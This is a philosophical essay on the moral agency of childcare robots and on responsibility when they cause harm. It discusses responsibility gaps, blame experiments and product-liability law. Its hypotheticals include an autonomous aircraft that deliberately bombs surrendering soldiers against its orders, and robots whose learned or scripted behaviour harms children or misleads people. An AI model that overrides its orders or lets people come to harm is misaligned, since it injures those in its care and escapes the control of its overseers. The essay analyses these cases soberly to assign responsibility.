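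They have a partial answer. A babysitter would not look like an agent if we observed only her neurons firing, but nobody concludes that she isn't one. They also argue that some levels are better than others, since we can compare levels by how well they serve a purpose. This is reasonable, but it makes the choice of level the important decision. If the father wants to predict what the robot will do tomorrow, what he sees from the doorway is enough. If he wants to know who should fix the waiting time, he needs a level that includes the company that wrote the formula. In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) object on these grounds that a level of abstraction taken out of context can hide the humans behind a computer system. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) also argues against the method's inventors, using the same levels to bring out differences between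 computers and human moral agents.

### Seeming to have a duty

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on Floridi and Sanders but sets stricter criteria. In his view, a robot does not have to be a person to be a moral agent. It qualifies if it is significantly autonomous, behaves intentionally and is in a position of responsibility towards some other moral agent.

He uses "autonomy" only in the engineering sense, meaning that nobody else is directly controlling the machine. The Mars rovers are not autonomous in this sense, and neither was the Faraday Future robot that sang to children in Brooklyn while an executive operated it. The nap robot is autonomous except when the father takes control from his phone.

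Sullins requires only that the robot's behaviour be so complex that people have to explain it by an "intention" to do good or harm. He does not require intentions in any deeper sense, since nobody can prove that humans have those either. The nap robot probably does not meet this requirement, because the father may say that it wants his daughter to learn to settle herself, but he could equally say that it waits for the length of time that worked best on other days.

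The condition about responsibility is the most interesting one for childcare. It requires the robot to fill a social role that carries duties, and to behave in a way that makes sense only if it "believes" that it has those duties. The belief need only be apparent, provided that it guides what the robot does. The condition presumably covers a two-year-old. Although Sullins speaks of responsibility to another moral agent, which she is not, his own example is a carer's duty to its patients, and some patients are not moral agents either. The nap robot fills the role of a carer, but on the afternoon of the fever it waited for the usual time. A better robot would have noticed that the cry was different, abandoned the nap and rung the father. If he had not answered, it would have rung a neighbour and stayed beside the cot. That behaviour would be hard to explain without saying that the robot took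 itself to be responsible for her.

Sullins discusses robots that care for the elderly and says that a robot that meets all his conditions is "not something that is currently on offer". A talking toy can now tell a child that it is there to look after her, even though it cannot phone anyone. Sullins's test is still useful if the tester ignores such claims and looks at what the robot does.

Sullins's reply to the logician Selmer Bringsjord is less convincing. Bringsjord's laboratory has a robot called PERI that either holds a globe, which represents a good act, or drops it, which represents a bad one. Bringsjord argues that PERI is not a moral agent because its program determines which it does, and adding a random element would only make the result random, not free. Sullins answers that culture and education programme people too. As with Johnson and Hew, that shows only that being programmed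 by humans does not rule out moral agency. PERI may still differ from a babysitter in the ways that matter.

Sullins also compares robots to guide dogs. When a dog leads a blind person safely across a road, people praise both the dog and its trainer. He admits that no robot of the near future will be as cognitively robust as a guide dog, but he thinks some robots are more like a guide dog than a hammer. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute rejects the comparison and argues that a dog can bear a share of moral responsibility but a machine cannot. For robots that do not meet his conditions, Sullins prefers the example of a guard dog. Its owner made the most important moral decision in choosing to keep and use it, and takes most of the praise or blame. This example fits the nap robot well, because the question about the fourteen minutes is mainly why anyone left a feverish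 child with a machine that could not recognise a fever.

### Free will without responsibility

Whether someone is "forced" to explain a robot's behaviour by its intentions depends partly on what they know. An engineer who knows how the robot works is forced to do so less often than a father who doesn't. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, avoids this problem by treating a good explanation in terms of beliefs and goals as evidence that a system really has them, not as what makes it have them. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to.

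On List's account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning that those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. List would not attribute free will to a thermostat or a simple chess computer, because we can explain their behaviour well without mentioning choice. The same reasoning applies to the nap robot as long as we can explain its behaviour by saying that it adjusts a waiting time.

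The better robot is a more promising candidate. The test of its causal control is whether its goal of keeping the child safe is what List calls a difference-making cause. It is one if the robot would not have rung the neighbour without that goal, and if it would have found some way to get help in similar circumstances, for example if the phone had been broken.

The robot's code might still be deterministic. List replies that what the robot can do depends on the level of description. It could do only one thing given every detail of its circuits, but given only that the child is crying, that her father isn't answering and that the robot wants her to be safe, it could ring the neighbour or keep trying the father. We explain choices, including human ones, in terms like these. Anyone who objects that the robot was never really able to do anything else must say the same about the father if his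 brain is deterministic.

However, List regards free will of this kind as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral agency, including a capacity for moral cognition. He thinks it plausible that great apes have free will, though non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral cognition. A robot without that capacity could likewise choose freely to let a child cry without being blameworthy. This weakens Sullins's case, because seeming to have intentions and duties is at most evidence that a robot meets some of the requirements for responsibility.

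### How a robot appears

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh starts with the people around the robot, unlike everyone discussed so far, who starts with what the robot can do. On his relational view, a being's moral status depends on how it appears to others and on its place in their social practices, not on properties that someone could find by examining it alone. He wanted to include robots in moral discussion while keeping the common intuition that humans are special. He thought Floridi and Sanders had given up that intuition by lowering the threshold for moral agency.

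The view draws on how people treat each other. The father didn't investigate whether his last babysitter had a mind before he trusted her or got cross with her. She looked and behaved like a responsible person, so he treated her as one. If his daughter says goodnight to the robot, her grandmother thanks it, and everyone says it "let her cry", the robot already has some of the same standing in the family. Coeckelbergh called this virtual moral agency and virtual responsibility because it rests on appearance.

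This is convincing as a description of how people come to treat something as an agent, but less convincing as an account of what makes something one. The manufacturer chose the robot's eyes and voice, perhaps precisely so that families would respond in this way. When the babysitter seems to understand that a child is ill, it is usually because she does. The appearance of understanding is much poorer evidence of the ability when a manufacturer can sell one without the other.

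### Blaming Robovie and Jarvis

Experiments give some idea of how readily people blame robots. For *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend fifteen minutes with a robot called Robovie. According to Time, the students had two minutes to find seven items in a scavenger hunt, and Robovie judged whether they had earned a $20 prize. The researchers had rigged the game, so Robovie always said the student had failed. If the student protested, it said things like "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that."

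Most of the students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In fifty-minute interviews, 26 of the 40 (65 per cent) said it was at least partly to blame. According to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, they blamed it less than they would a human but more than they would a vending machine. In the exchange that Time printed, Robovie told a student that it was "responsible" for its part in the decision, which may have encouraged some of the students to agree.

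In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared a robot directly with other agents. They analysed answers from 513 people in the United States, who each read one of twelve versions of a story about a farming company. In the story, Jarvis manages the potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions the weather was dry and many people fell ill, while in others rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved on seven-point scales.

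Whether Jarvis knew had the largest effect on blame. It accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while the kind of agent accounted for about 4 per cent. Participants judged the action about equally wrong whoever did it, though they blamed the robot somewhat less than the human employee in three of the four situations. They were also as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the employee did. They did not switch to saying that the robot merely "had information" when offered that wording, although Stuart and Kneer had expected them to.

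The strangest result was that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain happened to prevent any harm. People usually blame a human at least as much when things turn out badly, so Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. The difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not, so it needs replication. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once somebody has been hurt, people look beyond the robot for a human who is really responsible.

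Both studies have limits as evidence about childcare. Losing $20 is far less serious than finding one's child ill and neglected, and the participants who read about Jarvis never met him. The story also told them that the robot made its own decisions and, in half the versions, that it knew what would happen. As Stuart and Kneer acknowledge, participants may have been judging an imaginary robot far more capable than any real one. Bertram Malle and colleagues also found that people blamed robots more than humans for certain decisions with bad consequences, perhaps because they were less willing to accept a robot's justification, but Stuart and Kneer could not confirm this.

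### From being blamed to being blameworthy

Even if further studies found that most parents blame a childcare robot when it neglects a child, that would not make the robot blameworthy. Stuart and Kneer accept this, but they study blame because mistaken blame could still spread and come to matter in law, and because designers need to know how people will react. They also remark that the court of public opinion often decides whether someone is blameworthy. Public opinion often decides who is treated as guilty, but it can be wrong about who is guilty.

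The experiments suggest that being blamed and being blameworthy are different. The students blamed Robovie for a verdict that the researchers had fixed in advance. A student who learned this would have good reason to be annoyed at the researchers instead, and she would presumably think she had been wrong to blame Robovie, not that Robovie had stopped being blameworthy when she found out. The inverse outcome effect supports the same conclusion. If being blamed made a robot blameworthy, a robot that knowingly poisoned a village would be less blameworthy than one that took the same risk but did no harm because it rained.

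A relational philosopher does not have to defend every angry reaction, because she can say that moral status depends on a settled practice in which people give reasons and correct each other. But settled practices can also be wrong. Courts in medieval Europe tried and hanged pigs for killing children. These trials were public and solemn, but it is hard to believe that they made the pigs guilty.

Johnson and Miller avoid this problem by denying that there is a prior fact to discover. They regard the debate over artificial moral agents as a struggle over what computer systems should mean to people rather than an inquiry into what those systems truly are. They argue that people must settle that meaning, and should therefore choose concepts that keep a computer system tied to the humans who create and deploy it. Such concepts, like those in Johnson's earlier paper, would tie the nap robot to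 the company that designed it and the father who switched it on.

A relational philosopher can agree with Johnson and Miller that no prior fact settles whether a robot is a moral agent, and still resist their conclusion. A child who grows up asking a robot's permission and accepting its apologies may come to see it as an agent, whatever philosophers recommend. If no fact settles whether it is one, Johnson and Miller cannot say that she is mistaken, only that her view has bad consequences, such as the company getting too little blame.

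That consequence is a good reason to talk as they suggest. But the claim that there is no prior fact is plausible only if the question is how to use the words "moral agent". A family's habits can't change certain facts about the robot, such as whether it can tell a feverish cry from a tired one and whether it would get help if the father did not answer. Treating it as a responsible carer could even be dangerous, because the father might check on his daughter less often.

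## Who is responsible when a childcare robot does harm?

A family buys a robot that follows their eighteen-month-old son around the house. Whenever he comes within a metre of the stairs, it calls out and sends an alert to his mother's phone. In the first fortnight she gets dozens of alerts, nearly always when the stair gate is shut or she is holding his hand. She swipes them away and sometimes tells the robot to be quiet. The software counts each reaction as a sign that the warning was unwelcome, so the robot warns her a little less often. By the sixth week the warnings have stopped. One afternoon she leaves the gate open while she answers the door. The robot is two metres from the boy and does nothing, and he falls down nine stairs and breaks his arm.

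The case is hypothetical, but the robot would need little more than a camera and a simple learning rule. The open gate and the robot's silence both helped cause the fall, but it is harder to say whether anyone deserves blame for it.

### What each of them knew and controlled

*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* sets out two conditions that, in a tradition going back to Aristotle, a person must meet to deserve blame. The control condition is that she could control her actions and dispositions. The epistemic condition is that she was aware of what she was bringing about. In practice, people apply the epistemic condition more loosely. If a babysitter never thought to test the bath water and so didn't know it was scalding, parents would still blame her because she should have checked.

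The mother knew the gate was open and her son was nearby, and she could have shut it. She did not know that swiping away an alert taught the robot anything. She had noticed that the robot was quieter and assumed it had learned to recognise when she was there.

The software supplier wrote the learning rule. Its engineers knew that any warning would fade if people dismissed it often enough, though they did not know this had happened in this house. They could have exempted warnings about serious dangers, or made the robot tell the family before it stopped giving one.

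The maker built the robot's body, bought the software and sold the robot under its own name. It chose this software because customers had complained about constant alerts. It also decided which warnings the software could adjust, and nobody at the company thought to exclude the warning about stairs.

The robot had information about where the boy was and a low score for warning his mother. It controlled whether the alarm sounded, but only in a limited sense. Nothing in it represented a fall as bad for him, so it was not aware of what it was causing in the way the epistemic condition requires.

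Nobody, then, both knew that the robot had gone silent and was in a position to do something about it.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines produce more and more cases in which nobody has enough control to deserve blame. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from its manual, or from common knowledge, what it will do, so she has control over it and is responsible for how she uses it. For example, if someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

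A manual cannot describe what a learning machine will do after six weeks in a particular home. A programmer who writes every instruction can find a mistake and correct it. But a neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of many connections, and Matthias points out that its designers can discover what it has learned only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions and adjusts itself according to the results. It learns by making mistakes, so its designers have to permit some. If it keeps learning after it is sold, it may no longer behave as it did in the tests. Matthias concludes that control gradually passes from the designers to the machine and its surroundings, and that it would be unjust to blame the designers for what they could not control.

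One of Matthias's examples is based on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999 and that could learn new words and movements. He imagines an advanced version that learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

Matthias is right that nobody could have predicted this particular fall down the stairs, but blame rarely requires such a precise prediction. A nursery that leaves its front door unlocked is to blame if a child wanders out, even though it could not have predicted which child. The supplier's engineers could have predicted that parents would dismiss warnings about real dangers, because most such warnings come when an adult is already watching. The mother would mostly complain that the supplier sold the robot without properly advertising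 its dangers. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine this way, but he treats this as a separate point.

He also argues that society cannot do without learning machines, because fixed programs cannot handle tasks such as planetary exploration or controlling sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building. But warning a parent about the stairs doesn't require learning, because the simple boundary alarms of 2010 already did much the same. The supplier could have let the robot learn which songs the boy liked and kept the stair alarm fixed, so any responsibility gap here results from someone's design choice.

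### Sparrow's killer robots

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) gives a version of the argument that depends more on the machine's autonomy. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The aircraft has not misidentified them, and it has its own reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Even if they did not, Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame them once the aircraft had learned enough from experience to make choices they could neither predict nor control. That would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The commanding officer accepted a risk when she sent the aircraft out, as she would in firing a shell that might land off target. But if the aircraft really chose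 its own targets, she did not control the decisions she would be punished for. Sparrow thinks the aircraft itself could be responsible only if it could fittingly be punished, which would require it to be able to suffer in a way that could move people to sympathy.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be fully responsible. Matthias thinks that society must adapt its morality and laws to this gap in responsibility, but Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons at all, because respect for an enemy requires that somebody can answer for his death. A similar argument would keep highly autonomous robots away from children, since if a soldier's relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for his death and why it happened, the parents of an injured toddler are surely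 entitled to the same.

However, the staircase robot is very unlike Sparrow's aircraft. It had no reason for letting the boy fall and was not choosing among goals of its own. Sparrow himself says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were more like artillery, whose users remain responsible for it. His comparison with grown-up children does not fit well either. If the supplier collects data from the robot and sends it new software every month, the robot has not left the supplier's care.

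### Is anything missing?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for the fall to the supplier or anyone else, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the robot is not a fitting target of blame either, then there is nobody we ought to blame, so again there is no gap and it was a mistake to demand a culprit.

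If lightning had struck the boy, nobody would talk about a responsibility gap. Müller similarly observes that we do not assume somebody is responsible for every event, and suggests the real issue may be how to distribute risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap.

This is convincing for a freak accident but less so for the staircase case. Unlike lightning, the robot was sold to families to help watch their children, and a company made money from it. The boy's parents can therefore reasonably demand an explanation from the company before they know whether anyone was careless. Tigard could reply that this supports his view, because if the demand is legitimate, the company is answerable and there is no gap. That seems right for the staircase case.

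Writers on the responsibility gap disagree partly about what is supposed to be missing. According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, some ask who deserves punishment, while others ask who has to explain and justify what happened. An engineer who overlooked the stairs may not deserve punishment, but she still owes the family an explanation.

### Sharing responsibility, or accepting it in advance

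People already divide responsibility for complicated machines. In Müller's example, the manufacturer of a car is responsible for its technical safety, the driver for driving it, the mechanic for maintaining it and the public authorities for the state of the roads. For the robot, the supplier would be responsible for how the software learns, the maker for which warnings the software may change, and the mother for leaving the gate open. Her share seems small, because most parents have left a gate open for a minute and she had some reason to think that the robot would call out.

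One party's blame need not reduce another's. If two nursery workers see an open gate and walk past it, neither is half as guilty because the other did the same. This matters because the supplier and the maker will each be tempted to blame the other. The supplier can say that the maker drew up the list of adjustable warnings, and the maker can say that nobody told it a warning might disappear altogether, but each of them should have asked about that possibility.

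Another proposal is that someone should accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that a person could accept a prestigious position and in return agree to answer for what an artificial agent does, even if only this agreement connects her to its actions. A robot company could appoint a director of child safety on these terms. She would have a strong motive to find out before the launch whether an irritable parent could silence the stair alarm by accident.

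An agreement like this creates duties more easily than guilt. The director would owe the family an explanation, an apology and perhaps compensation, because she had promised them. But if she had tested the robot thoroughly and the failure was unforeseeable, it is hard to see how signing the agreement could make her careless. The company could not create the same duties by having the mother tap "I accept" when she set up the robot, because she gained no official role from it and the company knew far more about the risk than she did.

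### Resentment

Blame is also something people feel. The philosopher P. F. Strawson, in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, discussed what philosophers call reactive attitudes, which are responses to how other people treat us, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* gives the example of someone hurt by a friend's carelessness. She is upset because she expected better of him, and showing it can prompt him to apologise and take more care.

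Strawson contrasted reactive attitudes with the objective attitude, which is the exception between adults. When we take the objective attitude toward someone, we do not hold him responsible for what he does. We may still pity him or even feel some kinds of love for him. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* quotes Strawson's remark that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

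The mother might well shout at the robot, and people in experiments have readily blamed robots. But suppose an engineer then showed her that the robot's score for stair warnings had dropped almost to zero because she had swiped away so many alerts. Her anger at the robot would probably turn into the irritation people feel at a smoke alarm with a flat battery, and she would want somebody to reset the score. She would still resent the people who designed the robot to work that way, and might resent them more.

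### Could the robot be responsible in a limited sense?

Strawson's approach can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) bases her account of a responsible agent on how people actually hold each other responsible. These practices mostly deal with behaviour. We cannot see other people's motives, and we rarely ask someone why she did the right thing. A man who helps a neighbour to impress onlookers gets the same thanks as one who helps out of kindness. Gogoshin concludes that being responsible requires only the capacity to act reliably in line with moral norms. A robot with that capacity would be responsible and belong to the moral community.

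This is a limited kind of responsibility. Gogoshin contrasts it with moral autonomy, which involves acting directly for moral reasons, and does not think these robots would have such autonomy. Many adults may not have much of it either. Gogoshin leaves it to engineers to find out whether a robot can reliably follow moral norms, but adds that simple reinforcement learning could allow people's disapproval to change its behaviour.

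The staircase robot shows how this could go wrong. It was already responding to disapproval, and the mother's irritation taught it to keep quiet. Gogoshin's own analysis helps explain why, since blame attaches something unpleasant to an action but does not itself contain the reason the action was wrong, and it can respond directly only to what has already happened. The mother had no reason to blame the robot for failing to warn her until her son had fallen down the stairs.

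The robot does not qualify as responsible on Gogoshin's account because it could not be relied on to warn of danger, as any carer should. A more reliable robot might qualify, but it would also do less harm for which it could be held responsible.

### How adults correct young children

Adults treat young children somewhat similarly. Suppose the boy has a three-year-old sister. Her parents praise her when she shuts the stair gate and tell her off when she leaves it open, but they don't think she deserves blame as a babysitter would. Gogoshin describes how parents use rewards and sanctions before a child can understand why something matters. Later they explain their reasons, hoping the child will eventually do what is right because it is right. If the boy falls while his sister is still learning, her parents are responsible. So we can correct someone's behaviour without treating them as fully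 responsible, provided that somebody else is responsible.

The comparison with a robot fails because the girl is upset when her parents are cross, and more upset when her brother is hurt. *Find the Gap* points out that artificial systems neither feel moral emotions nor respond to other people's, and argues that the exchanges through which people become responsible therefore cannot begin with them. Gogoshin replies that a machine can comply without feelings. That may be true when the rule is known, but the girl who has seen her brother hurt may understand what the rule about the gate was for, and move his chair away from the oven without being told. Perhaps a future robot could understand this without feeling anything, but the staircase robot had only a score that went up or down.

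Parents also correct a child with her future in mind. They treat her as slightly more responsible than she is because this helps her become an adult who can answer for herself. The robot has no such future unless someone builds it to have one, and its owner may soon replace it. The supplier also designed the robot to stop warning parents about danger when they found the warnings annoying. Parents do not design their child in this way, so the supplier cannot claim the patience that people show to the parents of a difficult toddler.

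### Letting people off

Gogoshin considers an objection that the philosophers Dina Babushkina and John Danaher have made in different forms. The objection is that a robot cannot feel guilty or be a proper object of forgiveness, so blaming it creates a "blame vacuum" and encourages people to use it as a scapegoat. The supplier, for example, would benefit if newspapers reported that the robot had "decided" not to warn anyone.

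Gogoshin answers that some people, such as those struggling with addiction, also cannot give their victims what blame is supposed to provide. Society needs institutions that take responsibility on their behalf and provide redress to the victims, and Gogoshin thinks such institutions could do the same for robots. But Gogoshin concedes that the blame vacuum could cause serious problems if society has not first agreed on what robots should do. Such an institution could also make the scapegoating worse. If a public fund paid for the boy's treatment and the company contributed nothing, the company would have little reason to change the software.

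In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson argue that moral agency cannot be separated from responsibility, because holding someone responsible depends on penalties that they reliably want to avoid. People have lasting aversions to losing their freedom or status, but an engineer can give a machine an aversion and delete it a moment later. Floridi and Sanders, who separated moral agency from responsibility, proposed modifying or deleting artificial agents that misbehave, but Schmitz and Bryson think this no more holds an agent responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

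They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistake a machine for a moral agent. In their view, ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design machines and institutions, so people can avoid them.

Their argument is about government offices and relies on their narrow definition of a moral agent, but their practical advice also applies to the home. They insist that people who work with an AI system must be able to check that it works correctly, and repeat a warning about "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they could not control. The mother could easily become one. If the company writes in the manual that parents must supervise the child at all times, it can blame her for the open gate, although it gave her no way of knowing that the stair alarm had stopped. She would have known from a weekly message listing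 the warnings that the robot no longer gave.

### Who is liable in law

The boy's family may be able to get compensation without settling who deserves blame. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while rules from 1985 still govern earlier ones. Under the new directive, the family must prove that the robot was defective, that the boy was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, whether built into a device or supplied separately, unless it is free and open-source and was developed outside a commercial activity. The family could therefore claim against the maker, and also against the supplier if its software made the robot defective. Each would be liable for the full amount.

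A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale and the particular needs of the people it is meant for. The directive's preamble comes close to answering Matthias directly, since it holds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect lies in software they still control. They may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. It would be hard to use here, because a few weeks of testing with an impatient parent would have revealed the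 problem.

The mother's carelessness would not reduce her son's claim against the companies, although national law may allow the companies to recover some of the compensation from her. The robot is not liable because it is not a legal person and has no money.

The family might find it harder to win in Great Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable without proof of carelessness, but it defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software, though software built into a robot presumably counts as part of the robot. The bigger difficulty is that a producer has a defence if it can prove that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. The maker could say that the stair alarm worked when it delivered the robot. The family would reply that the robot was defective from the start, because it could unlearn a safety warning. If the court disagreed,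 the family could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show what the engineers should have known and could have done about it.

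## Can good childcare be reduced to rules?

The stair alarm that learned not to sound would have worked if its maker had written it as a fixed rule. An engineer might hope to write the rest of a carer's job as fixed rules too, starting with the most obvious one, that the carer must never let the child come to harm.

### A child on a climbing frame

Suppose a robot with this rule takes five-year-old Ruby to a playground with a two-metre climbing frame. When she starts to climb, the robot calls her down because she might fall. But she might also trip on the grass or bump into another child, so a robot that followed the rule strictly would never have brought her to the playground.

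The engineer adds a height limit to the rule, so Ruby may now climb freely below 1.2 metres. That is far too low for a nine-year-old and too high for a toddler, so he makes the limit depend on age. But one five-year-old may have climbed since she could walk while another has never hung from a bar, so he makes it depend on skill as well. Ruby is a good climber, but late in the afternoon she is tired and showing off to her cousins, so he adds her mood to the rule.

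The next exception is harder to write. For three weeks Ruby has stopped at the fourth rung and climbed down. Today she puts a foot on the fifth. She is frightened and more likely to fall there than on any rung she knows, but a good babysitter would probably stand underneath and say nothing. Height, age, skill and mood all affect how dangerous the climb is, and on the fifth rung the danger is also part of what makes the climb worth doing.

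Research on play gives this some support. The Norwegian researcher Ellen Sandseter defines risky play as thrilling play that could cause a physical injury, and lists climbing to great heights as one of its main kinds. In 2015, Mariana Brussoni and colleagues reviewed 21 papers on risky outdoor play and found mostly good effects, especially on how active children were, though they asked for better studies. A study that followed children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, found that those hurt in falls between the ages of five and nine were less likely than others to fear heights at eighteen. This is probably because fearless children climb more and so fall more, not because the falls made them brave. Still, the finding counts against the worry that a bad fall usually leaves a child afraid of heights.

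The engineer could add that Ruby may climb whenever the benefit to her outweighs the risk. But the robot would then need to judge how much a climb benefits her, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary. He could instead count a lost chance to climb as a harm. The rule "Never let the child come to harm" might then be correct, but the robot could not apply it without already knowing what was good for Ruby.

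The engineer still has more exceptions to add. The girl's hands may be slippery with sun cream, or a small boy may be sitting where she would land. A computer could store a million such exceptions, but the engineer learns which one to add next only when he, or somebody else with good judgement, notices a case where the existing list gives the wrong answer.

### Why the exceptions might never end

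The philosopher John McDowell argued in his 1979 essay *Virtue and Reason* that no list of this kind could capture what a good person knows. He follows Aristotle, who thought that general statements about how to behave hold only for the most part. McDowell holds that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires of her, and that this sensitivity is a form of knowledge. If she tried to write it down as a code, she would eventually meet a case in which applying the code mechanically seemed wrong to her. This could happen even if she hadn't changed her mind, because the code had never fully expressed what she thought.

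McDowell thinks we should not assume that a babysitter who is consistently kind must be following a formula, even one she is unaware of. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add two, continues the series correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, insisting that he is going on in the same way. His teacher can give him a further rule for interpreting the first, but he could misunderstand that too. People continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, McDowell thinks, consistent kindness may depend on it too.

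This is a good reply to the claim that there *must* be a formula, but it does not show that there is none. A calculator can add two correctly without sharing anyone's sense of sameness.

Jonathan Dancy argues more specifically, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him. But if you find out that he stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you have no reason to return it to *him*. Ruby's fear may work similarly. It is usually a reason to lift her down, but on the fifth rung it is part of the reason to leave her there, because she is learning to manage fear and could not do so if she felt none.

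A defender of principles can describe the same case differently. Ruby's fear still counts against leaving her on the frame, but the value of overcoming it counts for more. It is hard to tell from one example which description is right. The engineer would need to know, though, because if Dancy is correct, a program that always counted fear as a reason against an action could be wrong about whether it counts for or against, not just about how much it counts.

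### Principles that nobody can list

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued that principles can allow for everything Dancy describes. One such principle might be that a child's fear is a reason to help her unless she has chosen a challenge she can manage. Dancy can ask how anyone knows that the principle will need no further exceptions.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith offered a more ambitious reply in 2000. If two situations are alike in every other respect, they cannot differ in what is right. So there is, in principle, a gigantic list that matches every possible playground situation with the right response. The list also seems to have a pattern, because children learn what "kind" and "unfair" mean from a limited number of examples and then apply the words to new ones. It is difficult to see how they could do that if the examples had nothing in common.

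Good childcare could follow principles that nobody has fully stated, just as English does. A three-year-old who says "I goed" is applying a past-tense rule that nobody taught her and that she could not state. Linguists have not finished describing English, but nobody concludes that it has no grammar. McDowell and Dancy have not proved that good childcare lacks such principles.

The reply is little help to the engineer, however, who needs to know what the principles are, not just that they exist. It is more encouraging to someone who hopes a machine could learn the pattern from examples, as language models learned grammar.

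### Asimov's laws

Engineers have designed machines to be sensitive to ethical considerations without waiting for philosophers to agree. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 such machines that had been built or specified in enough detail to build.

The best-known rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. In his stories, a robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with this first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws. Many of the stories are about how these laws go wrong.

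Sharkey explains why nobody can simply turn Asimov's laws into code. A programmer would have to make the robot foresee every consequence of what it did or failed to do, including how people would react. The robot would also have to recognise harm, which can be psychological or appear years later, although the laws seem to be mainly about immediate physical safety. At the playground, the rule against allowing harm through inaction would be disastrous, because the robot would have to stop Ruby and every other child from climbing. And because Ruby is a human being, it would have to obey her whenever it could see no harm in what she wanted.

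Sharkey also cites an objection from 2009 that robots could not understand ordinary language well enough to follow orders. Language models have largely solved this problem. A robot that uses a language model can make good sense of "don't let her go too high", but it still needs to work out how high is too high. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that a programmer can implement a general term like this only in a reduced form, preferably with a single clear interpretation. In practice, a term such as "harm" becomes something a sensor can measure or a simulation can predict.

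### The robot that dithered

Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a minimally ethical robot that blocks other robots before they reach a hole. It shows how much a programmer can do with such a reduced idea of harm. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) first describes a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole. The robot rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If it turns left or stands still, its own score is 0 but the human's is 10. If it goes straight on, both scores are 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the human at low speed, and both scores are 4.

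The programmers gave the robot a short rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses what is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses whatever is least dangerous for the human. In this case, it turns right and causes a small collision to prevent a fatal fall.

The experiment used small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot, A, had the rule and the position of the hole. Another, H, stood in for the human and drove straight at the hole, which it could not detect. Twice a second, a simulator on a laptop predicted the results of about thirty possible actions by A over the next ten seconds. A intercepted H every time.

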